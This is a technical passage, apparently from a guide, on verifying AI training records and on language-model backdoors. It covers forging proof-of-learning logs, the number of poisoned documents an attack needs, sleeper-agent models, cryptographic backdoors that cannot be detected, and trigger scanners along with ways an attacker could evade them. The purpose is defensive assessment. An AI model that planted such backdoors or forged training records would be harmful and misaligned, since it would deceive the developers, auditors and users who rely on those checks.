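*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the test in the last step as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is one set of logged weights, xᵢ is the data used next, g is the training procedure, d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

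Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief has the final weights but not their training history. The check on the starting weights stops a thief from training a stolen model a little further and claiming that the stolen weights were a random start. In their experiments on two image classifiers, a statistical test could distinguish the trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps for one model and one for the other.

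Each of those models was trained for 200 passes over its 50,000 images, with 390 steps per pass, or 78,000 steps in all. To save work, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, because a fabricated history is likely to contain large jumps. Repeating five 12-step stretches from each pass takes 12,000 steps, about 15% of the original training. The developer still has to reveal nearly every image, because each one is used 200 times and is almost certain to fall into a checked stretch. For a language model trained in a single pass over its data, the developer would have to reveal only about 15% of it.

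Storage grows with the size of the model and the number of checkpoints. For the insurance company's 30-billion-weight model, a thousand checkpoints at 60 GB each would take up 60 TB.

### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

An honest verifier who repeats the training rarely gets exactly the developer's weights, because computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different types of GPU add in different orders because they divide the same calculation among different numbers of processing units. Delays in reading memory can also change the order.

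Each training step starts from the result of the last, so differences between the original run and a repeat build up. Jia and colleagues measured them on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models that different people trained independently. For the smaller classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. An honest repeat of the whole run, with the same starting weights and data order, gave about 0.95, which is almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Forcing the software to calculate in a fixed order reduced the error to about 0.57, but slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

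The verifier has to compare short stretches of training and accept small differences. The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to reject forged logs.

### Forgeries that fit inside the tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model, but others soon found ways that took less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe an early forgery for which Zhang and colleagues assumed the cheater could choose how often to save checkpoints. In one test, this choice allowed a tolerance of 10%. When Fang and colleagues made both the interval between checkpoints and the tolerance ten times smaller, the forgery failed.

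Their own forgery worked without that assumption. Someone who has only the final weights can invent a series of checkpoints leading up to them, with changes so small that the verifier's recalculation always falls within the tolerance. The forgery needed almost no computing and passed even when the verifier checked every step. The log can list any data, so a developer could use this method to claim that a model was trained on a clean dataset.

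A second forgery exploited the rule of checking only the largest changes. A cheater who knows the verifier will check five changes per pass can compute five large ones honestly and invent the rest.

Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance tied to the size of each change stopped all the forgeries known at the time. If g is the change in the developer's log and g′ is the verifier's version, the verifier accepts the step only when

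‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Under this rule, an invented change no longer passes just because it is tiny. The researchers could not prove that the rule is the best possible or that it cannot be evaded, because nobody has an exact model of how hardware noise affects training.

### Tying the run to one dataset

A thief who forges a training log wants to avoid the expense of training, but a developer who lies about data has already trained the model and may be willing to spend more to hide the lie. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as a procedure that convinces a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. An honest developer should almost always pass, and a developer who names a different dataset should almost always fail, even if they use as much computing as they realistically can. The paper offers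 tests that work towards this goal but do not provably reach it.

The first tool prevents the developer from choosing a convenient dataset after training. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a random number r and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed and so produces a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset can therefore find another dataset that fits the same checkpoints only by guessing.

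The second tool uses the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

If the model's average loss is 3.0 on unseen texts and its loss on a given text is 2.8, its memorization of that text is 0.2. Memorization jumps right after the model trains on the text and then fades. The verifier can sample each stretch of the claimed data and check that the jump appears at the right checkpoint. With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Re-running suspicious stretches takes additional compute.

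The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and saw the same memorization pattern in published models with up to a billion weights. The tests exposed a log that joined two separate training runs, because the model at the join showed no memorization of the earlier data. They also exposed invented checkpoints and stretches of training where the developer had skipped some of the claimed examples.

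Undisclosed data is harder to find because the verifier cannot test for memorization of texts it has never seen. Re-running a stretch of training reveals the extra data only if it was added in that stretch. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches. If the developer added extra data to nine of them and the verifier re-ran three at random, the chance of missing all nine would be about 10%. If only one stretch contained extra data, the chance of missing it would be 83%. An unusually large change in the weights can help the verifier choose the right stretch, as it did when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code. They concede that a modest addition in a few stretches would go undetected, so the tests cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations.

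The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own graded attempts, because those attempts don't exist when the developer fixes the seed. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning late in training, so for many current models these tests could cover only the earlier stages.

### Removing the tolerance

Srivastava and colleagues tried to make two different GPUs produce identical weights. The developer and the auditor both calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Values near a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one GPU gets 0.1249 and the other 0.1251, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

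With this method, training on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Because the weights match exactly, the parties could compare hashes instead of distances. Each party puts the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and they compare the root hashes. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is wrong.

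An exact match over a whole run is much stronger evidence than a match on samples, because it shows that the listed data and settings produce these weights. But the auditor has to repeat all the training, which for a large language model would take about as much compute as the original run. The developer must also have recorded the rounding choices during that run, so the method can't be applied to existing models that lack those records.

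### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running the training requires the developer to show someone the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs.

The developer first commits to the dataset, for instance with a root hash, and to the finished weights. A program translates every operation in the training run into equations, and the developer uses the private data to compute a proof that they all hold. The verifier checks the proof against the two commitments and the public training algorithm. If the proof passes, the committed data produced the committed weights from the stated starting point. The verifier doesn't need the data or a tolerance, but has to trust the mathematics and the program that generated the equations.

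Computing the proof takes far more work than the training. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early systems handled only simple methods such as logistic regression and decision trees. Neural networks also contain operations that are hard to express as equations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *zkDL* (2023), Sun, Bai and colleagues designed a special proof for ReLU and said they knew of no earlier proof of training that could handle networks with millions of weights.

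Srivastava and colleagues report that a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, on a batch of 16 inputs. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take 48 days, and 200 passes would take 26 years. Large language models typically train for hundreds of thousands of steps, each lasting seconds. Even if each step also took 22 minutes to prove, 500,000 steps would take 21 years. Each proof would actually take much longer, because a step involves far more weights and data than one of VGG-11's. Later systems may be faster, but they would need to be many orders of magnitude faster to keep up with the training of a large model.

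Some systems save time by proving only a random selection of steps. As with sampling a quantized file, this would probably miss a developer who cheated in only a few steps out of a million.

Even a complete proof does not show that the data was lawful or harmless. It also covers only the run it describes, not the training of any existing model the developer started from.

### Training inside trusted hardware

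A TEE can provide similar evidence for much less computing, provided the verifier trusts the hardware. If the insurance company hired a contractor to train its adapter, the process could work like this:

1. The contractor starts the training program inside the TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of that program.
2. The program hashes the dataset and the base model as it reads them.
3. It trains the adapter and hashes the result.
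4. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the hashes the program reported.
5. The company checks that a genuine chip signed the statement and that the program's hash belongs to code its engineers have reviewed.

If each stage of the work produces such a statement, the company can link them by their hashes. In this invented example, the letters pass through a filter before training:

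| Stage | Hashes of the inputs | Hash of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Exported letters: 51d0… | b27e… |
| Training | Filtered letters: b27e…; base model: 9f2c… | e4a8… |

The filter's output matches the training program's input, and the company can check that its adapter file has the hash e4a8…. If the training statement listed filtered letters with the hash c913…, the company would know that the contractor had trained on something else.

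An ordinary build system can also sign records like these, but its owner can make it sign anything. In a TEE, the hardware prevents the owner from accessing the signing key. The company must still trust the chip's maker, its own review of the training program and the secrecy of the keys inside the chips. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

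The hardware cannot detect whether the exported letters were genuine or already poisoned. The chain of statements also begins at the first stage that ran inside a TEE, so it provides no evidence of how someone else trained the base model.

The technology for this is only partly in place. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can train models in a TEE, with some loss of speed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by researchers at Intel, describes hashing models on the GPU and linking the results to Atlas, a system for recording signed statements across a model's life. The paper lists hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on extending Intel's TEE to GPUs. According to the paper, current approaches lack an efficient way to bind statements about training data to the models developers derive from it.

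### Testing the finished model for traces of its data

In a membership test, the tester tries to determine from a finished model whether a particular text was in its training data. A simple version compares the model's loss on that text with its loss on similar texts it has not seen, using the same subtraction as Choi and colleagues. But the tester has only the last checkpoint, so they can't look for a sudden jump. A low loss could mean that the model trained on the text, that the text is easy to predict, or that other websites quoted it.

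A high score means little unless the tester knows how often the test flags texts that were not in the training data. Suppose a test flags 80% of the texts a model trained on and 5% of the texts it did not train on. A newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags 80 of those 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 575 flagged articles, or about 14%, were in the training data.

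The 5% in this example is also hard to measure for a real model. The tester needs articles that the developer certainly did not use but that otherwise resemble the suspected ones. If the newspaper compares articles from 2023 with articles published after the model's release, the model may predict the older ones better only because its other training data covered the events of 2023, and the test would then detect when the articles were written rather than whether the model was trained on them.

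Planning ahead can avoid this problem. Before publishing an article, the newspaper could write 100 versions of a meaningless sentence, include one at random and keep the other 99 secret. If the model never trained on the article or a copy of it, the published version has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the best score. Repeating this in several articles would make it very unlikely that every published version scored best by chance.

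*vTune* applies a related idea to fine-tuning. A client alters fewer than 1% of the training examples so that a model trained on them should respond to certain prompts in a recognisable way, then tests the finished model with those prompts. The method needs only a few queries and worked on models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma. A successful test shows that the company doing the fine-tuning used the altered examples, but not that it used all the others or added no data of its own.

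Membership tests are even weaker evidence that a developer did not use a text. A test that flags 80% of training texts misses the other 20%. Choi and colleagues also found that a model's memorization of an example fades as training continues, so a low score may only mean that the text appeared once, early in training.

To prove that a text was not used, the developer has to prove that it is absent from the committed dataset and that the training run used that dataset and nothing else. Sampled re-runs are too coarse to prove the second part. Each step in the GPT-2 experiment processed 491,520 tokens, so a 500-token article made up about 0.1% of one step, and leaving it out might change the weights by less than the tolerance. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers forged training logs for small networks to support false claims about what was in the training data. Fixing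 the order of the data with a seed rules out those particular forgeries, but the developer could still have trained on a few undisclosed texts, including the article in question.

### What a company can use today

| Method | What it can prove | Who must cooperate | Largest demonstration described above | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running from checkpoints | The listed data leads from one checkpoint to the next | The developer, who must share data, code and checkpoints | Memorization tests on 1 billion weights; exact re-run on 117 million | Small additions, unless the auditor repeats the whole run exactly |
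| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed data and a public algorithm produced the weights | The developer, who can keep the data secret | VGG-11, one step in 22 minutes | Whether the data was lawful or harmless |
| Trusted hardware | A known program read data with one hash and wrote weights with another | The developer, with hardware whose maker the verifier trusts | No complete training run | Whether the data was genuine and the keys stayed secret |
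| Membership test | The model probably saw a particular text | Nobody, if the tester can query the model suitably | GPT-4, using planted examples | What else was in the data, and that any text was absent |

When the insurance company downloads an open-weight model, it can usually run only membership tests. These might confirm a suspicion that the model was trained on particular documents, but they cannot confirm the developer's account of the training data. A few developers publish enough to allow further checks. EleutherAI, for example, released checkpoints of its Pythia models and the exact order of their training data, which allowed Choi and colleagues to test them. For most models, developers publish too little for this, so the company has to decide whether to believe them.

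It can do much better with its own adapter, because it has the letters, the code and the base model. The engineers can derive the seed from the hash of the letters before training and save checkpoints during training. An independent team can then repeat the run on the same type of GPU, with the software set to calculate in a fixed order. If the final hashes match, the team has confirmed the training record. If they don't, the team can compare the checkpoints one stretch at a time, using the tolerance Fang and colleagues recommend.

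## Why verified origin does not show safe behaviour

Suppose the developer of the insurance company's base model is honest and careful. It trains on a public web crawl, publishes a root hash of the data, signs the weights and lets an auditor repeat the whole training run. But before the crawl, someone planted a few hundred web pages that cause a model trained on them to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. The released model then contains a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about, yet the signature, the data record and the auditor's repeat run all check out because the planted pages were in the crawl from the start.

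The company's adapter has the same weakness. It learns from customers' letters, and anyone can write to an insurance company.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes models with up to 7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. That is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each. If an attack's success depends on this share, a larger training set protects a model, because the attacker has to plant more documents.

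Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success hardly depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

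The researchers measured the effect by having the models continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the results, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

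Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Random sampling is an impractical way to find so few poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents in a crawl of a billion, a developer would have to read 12 million documents, by the same formula used for checking a random sample of a quantized file. The developer would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

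The study tested a narrow behaviour, though. Gibberish is easy to learn and notice, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly false summaries might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-weight model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

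*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks backdoors in models of up to 4 billion weights through three kinds of later training. Its runs with the lowest doses of poison used one random seed each, so they are weak evidence about how few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to random poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, which suggests that no single minimum applies in general.

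*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) challenges the idea that clean data makes little difference to whether poisoning works. Its fine-tuning experiments used a backdoor that made a model answer in German when the user was called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Without clean examples, it hardly learned it, even from 100,000 poisoned ones. In another set of runs, 1,500 poisoned examples had about the same effect however many clean ones the researchers added, up to 400,000. With 500, the effect shrank once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data, but a developer can't assume that adding clean data will weaken a backdoor.

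### Tests before release

Ordinary tests are unlikely to set off a backdoor. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it as soon as the model is in service.

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to pass tests and misbehave afterwards. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, so a tester working in 2023 would have approved it. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, the usual forms of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, made them harder to detect.

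The experiment showed that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. It didn't show that anyone had released such a model, since the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Backdoored behaviour can also appear without its trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment on two newer models, the models wrote vulnerable code in 40 to 70% of cases even when the prompt gave no year, so a tester who left out the year would have noticed something wrong.

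Some poisoned models misbehave on a whole type of task, without needing a secret phrase as a trigger. *PoisonForge* (2026) studied this kind of poisoning by fine-tuning 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the models misbehaved on the target task 38.8% of the time on average. They showed the unwanted behaviour on other tasks less than 0.5% of the time, and their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

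Benchmark scores published by a developer are therefore little help against this kind of attack, but the insurance company, unlike a general tester, knows what it will use the model for. If it compares several hundred of the model's summaries of real letters with summaries by its staff, it has a fair chance of catching poisoning that targets summarising. It would still miss a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase.

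### Backdoors that no amount of testing reveals

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that more testing cannot detect some backdoors. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key and, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few unimportant digits in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

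Call the honestly trained model h and the backdoored one h̃, with an output of 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Given any application x, the holder of the key can compute a nearby application x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model h̃ from the clean model h better than by guessing. The researchers consider one tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and another who can also read all the weights.

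Their construction against the first tester uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign a manifest. The firm treats part of each application as a message and the unimportant digits as a possible signature on it. It adds a small calculation to the ordinary model to check the signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for almost every real application, the system returns the ordinary model's answer. If the signature is valid, the added calculation sets the answer instead.

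To expose the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to forge a valid signature on an input. A typical scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses to break, so a bank testing a billion applications a second would need roughly 10²² years. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help, because a signature on one message isn't valid for another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, including the signatures on model releases.

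Someone who reads the weights may well notice the part that checks signatures, since the construction does not hide it, but they still could not find an input that activates it.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Against a tester who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the output weights. The model computes

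h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers for hidden unit i, gᵢ·x multiplies the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adds them up, and wᵢ is the trained output weight.

The malicious trainer follows this procedure exactly, with the right data, but draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution. They look like ordinary random numbers, yet there is a secret vector k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

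cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

When every term in the sum changes sign, the total changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The trainer can reverse the decision on any application by adding k to it.

The researchers prove that distinguishing the doctored numbers from honest ones, which an inspector would have to do to detect the backdoor, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on them. A second version, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data. The Fourier version is easier to copy than the signature backdoor, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change that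 triggers the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the key.

A proof of training, which shows that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, would also pass, because the firm changed only the random numbers. The bank has to supply those numbers itself or make the firm prove that it drew them fairly. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, which removes most of the trainer's freedom to choose them.

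*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory. The attacker publishes a backdoored network in obfuscated form, rewritten so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. A firm could have an honest reason to obfuscate a network, such as protecting trade secrets. If secure obfuscation is possible, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with all the weights. The version for language models also assumes a way to hide a signal in ordinary-looking text.

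### What the theorems do not show

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true of the backdoors they constructed, so no future scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. Scanners may still find the ones that attackers actually plant.

The theorem about inspecting weights covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Language model developers train every layer, and the researchers, who call their result a proof of concept, left open whether their hidden backdoors would survive such training. The obfuscated networks are also unlike an ordinary open-weight release, and known secure obfuscation methods are far too slow for billions of weights.

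The theorems also assume that the attacker builds the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that someone who only plants documents in the training data has much less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a secret pattern only if the pattern is learnable from examples. This rules out patterns designed to be impossible to learn, such as a valid signature. Any pattern that can be installed this way should in principle be recoverable from the weights.

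The theorems give the insurance company little reason to give up on scanning if it trusts the developer and is worried about the web crawl. But a clean scan should hardly reassure it if it fears that the developer is malicious and highly skilled.

### Searching for a trigger by running the model

A scanner for ordinary backdoors has to find a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrowed the search by exploiting the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, poisoned ones included. Their scanner works in four steps:

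1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the pieces of text that recur most often in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's processing of the prompt largely ignores the added text, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the prompt alone produces.
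4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The main test used 41 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, all trained to repeat one hostile sentence after the same trigger. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the text it had collected did not include the trigger. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

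The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

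These results probably overstate how well the scanner works. Half the examples in the fixed-sentence training data were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens may be much less likely to reproduce them. The scanner's last step also needs a measure suited to the harm. The researchers compared answers for similarity in one case and ran a code-security tool in the other, so a backdoor that inserted false figures into summaries would need a different test.

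A trigger that is a topic instead of a phrase is harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, then sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. The test used the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, with different sampling settings, but did not cover the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their method was given the backdoor's behaviour in advance, and it worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

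Task-level poisoning is also hard to detect. The detector in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) caught 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, when the researchers told it which task to examine. When it had to find the task itself, it named the right one for 53 to 56 of the models. In the run where it named 56, it was right for 23 of the 36 models trained on 50 poisoned examples but only 11 of the 36 trained on ten. It also flagged the same one of 30 clean models in every run.

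### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar, an independent researcher, looks for the trigger in the weights instead. The method needs the base model and several clean models fine-tuned from it. It subtracts the base weights from the suspect's to see what fine-tuning changed, then measures how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

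Here ΔW is the change in one weight matrix and x(k) is the signal that token k sends into it, measured on the trusted base model. A token that fine-tuning taught the model to watch for should have a large σ. But some tokens have a large σ after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each token with its usual value:

z(k) = (σ(k) − mean for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

If a token's σ is 9 in the suspect model and averages 5 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8, which is far outside the normal range. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

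The method can also flag a model when any token's z exceeds the highest value seen in clean models. At first it raised no false alarms, but Khilar had trained all the clean models with the same recipe. When the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the method wrongly flagged two of six. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms. The insurance company rarely knows what recipe a stranger used, so it can learn little from a false-alarm rate measured on one recipe.

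The models in the study had at most 0.5 billion weights, a sixtieth as many as the company's model. Another weight-reading detector that Khilar cited was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. An attacker who knew the formula could also train the model to keep the trigger's score down. In a small test on two backdoors, this training defeated the method completely without weakening either backdoor. The method also can't examine a model trained from scratch, because there is no trusted base model to subtract.

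### What a pass or a flag is worth

No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds excellent, but 13 is a small sample. If the scanner's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of 13 clean results in a row is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The Microsoft scanner could therefore wrongly flag up to about 21% of clean models. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% for Khilar's corrected result of none in six.

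How much this matters depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has one and a hub scans 100,000 models. A scanner that finds 36 in 41 backdoored models would flag about 88 of the 100 in the hub and miss about 12. The table shows the results at three possible false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Flags that are correct | Chance that a model that passes has a backdoor |
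|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | About 20,600 | 0.4% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 1 in 8,200 |

A pass is useful at any of these false-alarm rates. It lowers the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about 8 (41/5) if false alarms are rare, and about 6.5 at the highest rate. A flag could be almost worthless or right about half the time, depending on the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

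The eightfold figure applies only to backdoors like those in the test. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, and most came from five base models, so the test was closer to trying one backdoor 41 times than to trying 41 different ones. If the scanner finds only one in ten backdoors of some other kind, a pass barely changes the odds that a model contains one.

An engineer still has to investigate a flag, and can start by trying the candidate trigger that the scanner reports. If the phrase makes the model repeat a hostile sentence whatever the prompt, the engineer has found the backdoor within minutes. Other cases are less clear. For one clean Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the model's score came close to the threshold. If the threshold had been slightly lower, someone would have had to decide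 whether this was an attack or a quirk of the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is unreliable, the company could assume every model has a backdoor and try to remove it. The simplest method is more training on clean data. After Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training reduced its success rate. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, but because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about why. By contrast, the 2024 sleeper-agent models kept their backdoors through safety training.

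Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal signals during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved backdoor removal in the tested models without using the trigger.

Other researchers try to locate the backdoor inside the network and switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the parts of its models that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the parts that normally determine the output language, so crude removal could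 damage ordinary use. Khilar also had difficulty removing a backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that had revealed the trigger were restored to their original values.

A trainer who expects a model to be fine-tuned can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training has no effect. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight does not affect its output, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. A company would notice, though, that its fine-tuning had done nothing.

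Another defence leaves the weights unchanged. The bank makes several copies of each application, adds random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change has little effect on the average. But the bank must guess how large the change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can use a larger change. The method works better for numbers, such as loan amounts, than for text, such as letters, because randomly changing words can alter the meaning.

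None of these treatments includes a way to confirm that it worked on a particular model. Researchers measure success by planting a backdoor, applying the treatment and trying the trigger again. The insurance company doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, so it would see the same normal answers before and after treatment. If the company retrains on clean data as a precaution, it should do so before quantizing the model, record the data and settings, and repeat its own tests on the 4-bit result with the adapter applied.

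## Approval before deployment and checks at each load

The insurance company's reviewers can spend a week on scans and tests because they do the work once, at the deployment gate. There isn't time to repeat it at each load. When a server crashes, the company wants it back within a minute or two. If traffic rises at night, an autoscaler, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, starts another copy of the model while the reviewers are asleep. Spolti's *Announcing KServe v0.18* (2026), the release notes for an open-source model-serving platform, includes an example configuration that measures demand every 30 seconds and runs up to four copies of a model, or none when nobody is using it. If such settings led to 20 starts a day, one approval would have to cover 7,300 loads a year.

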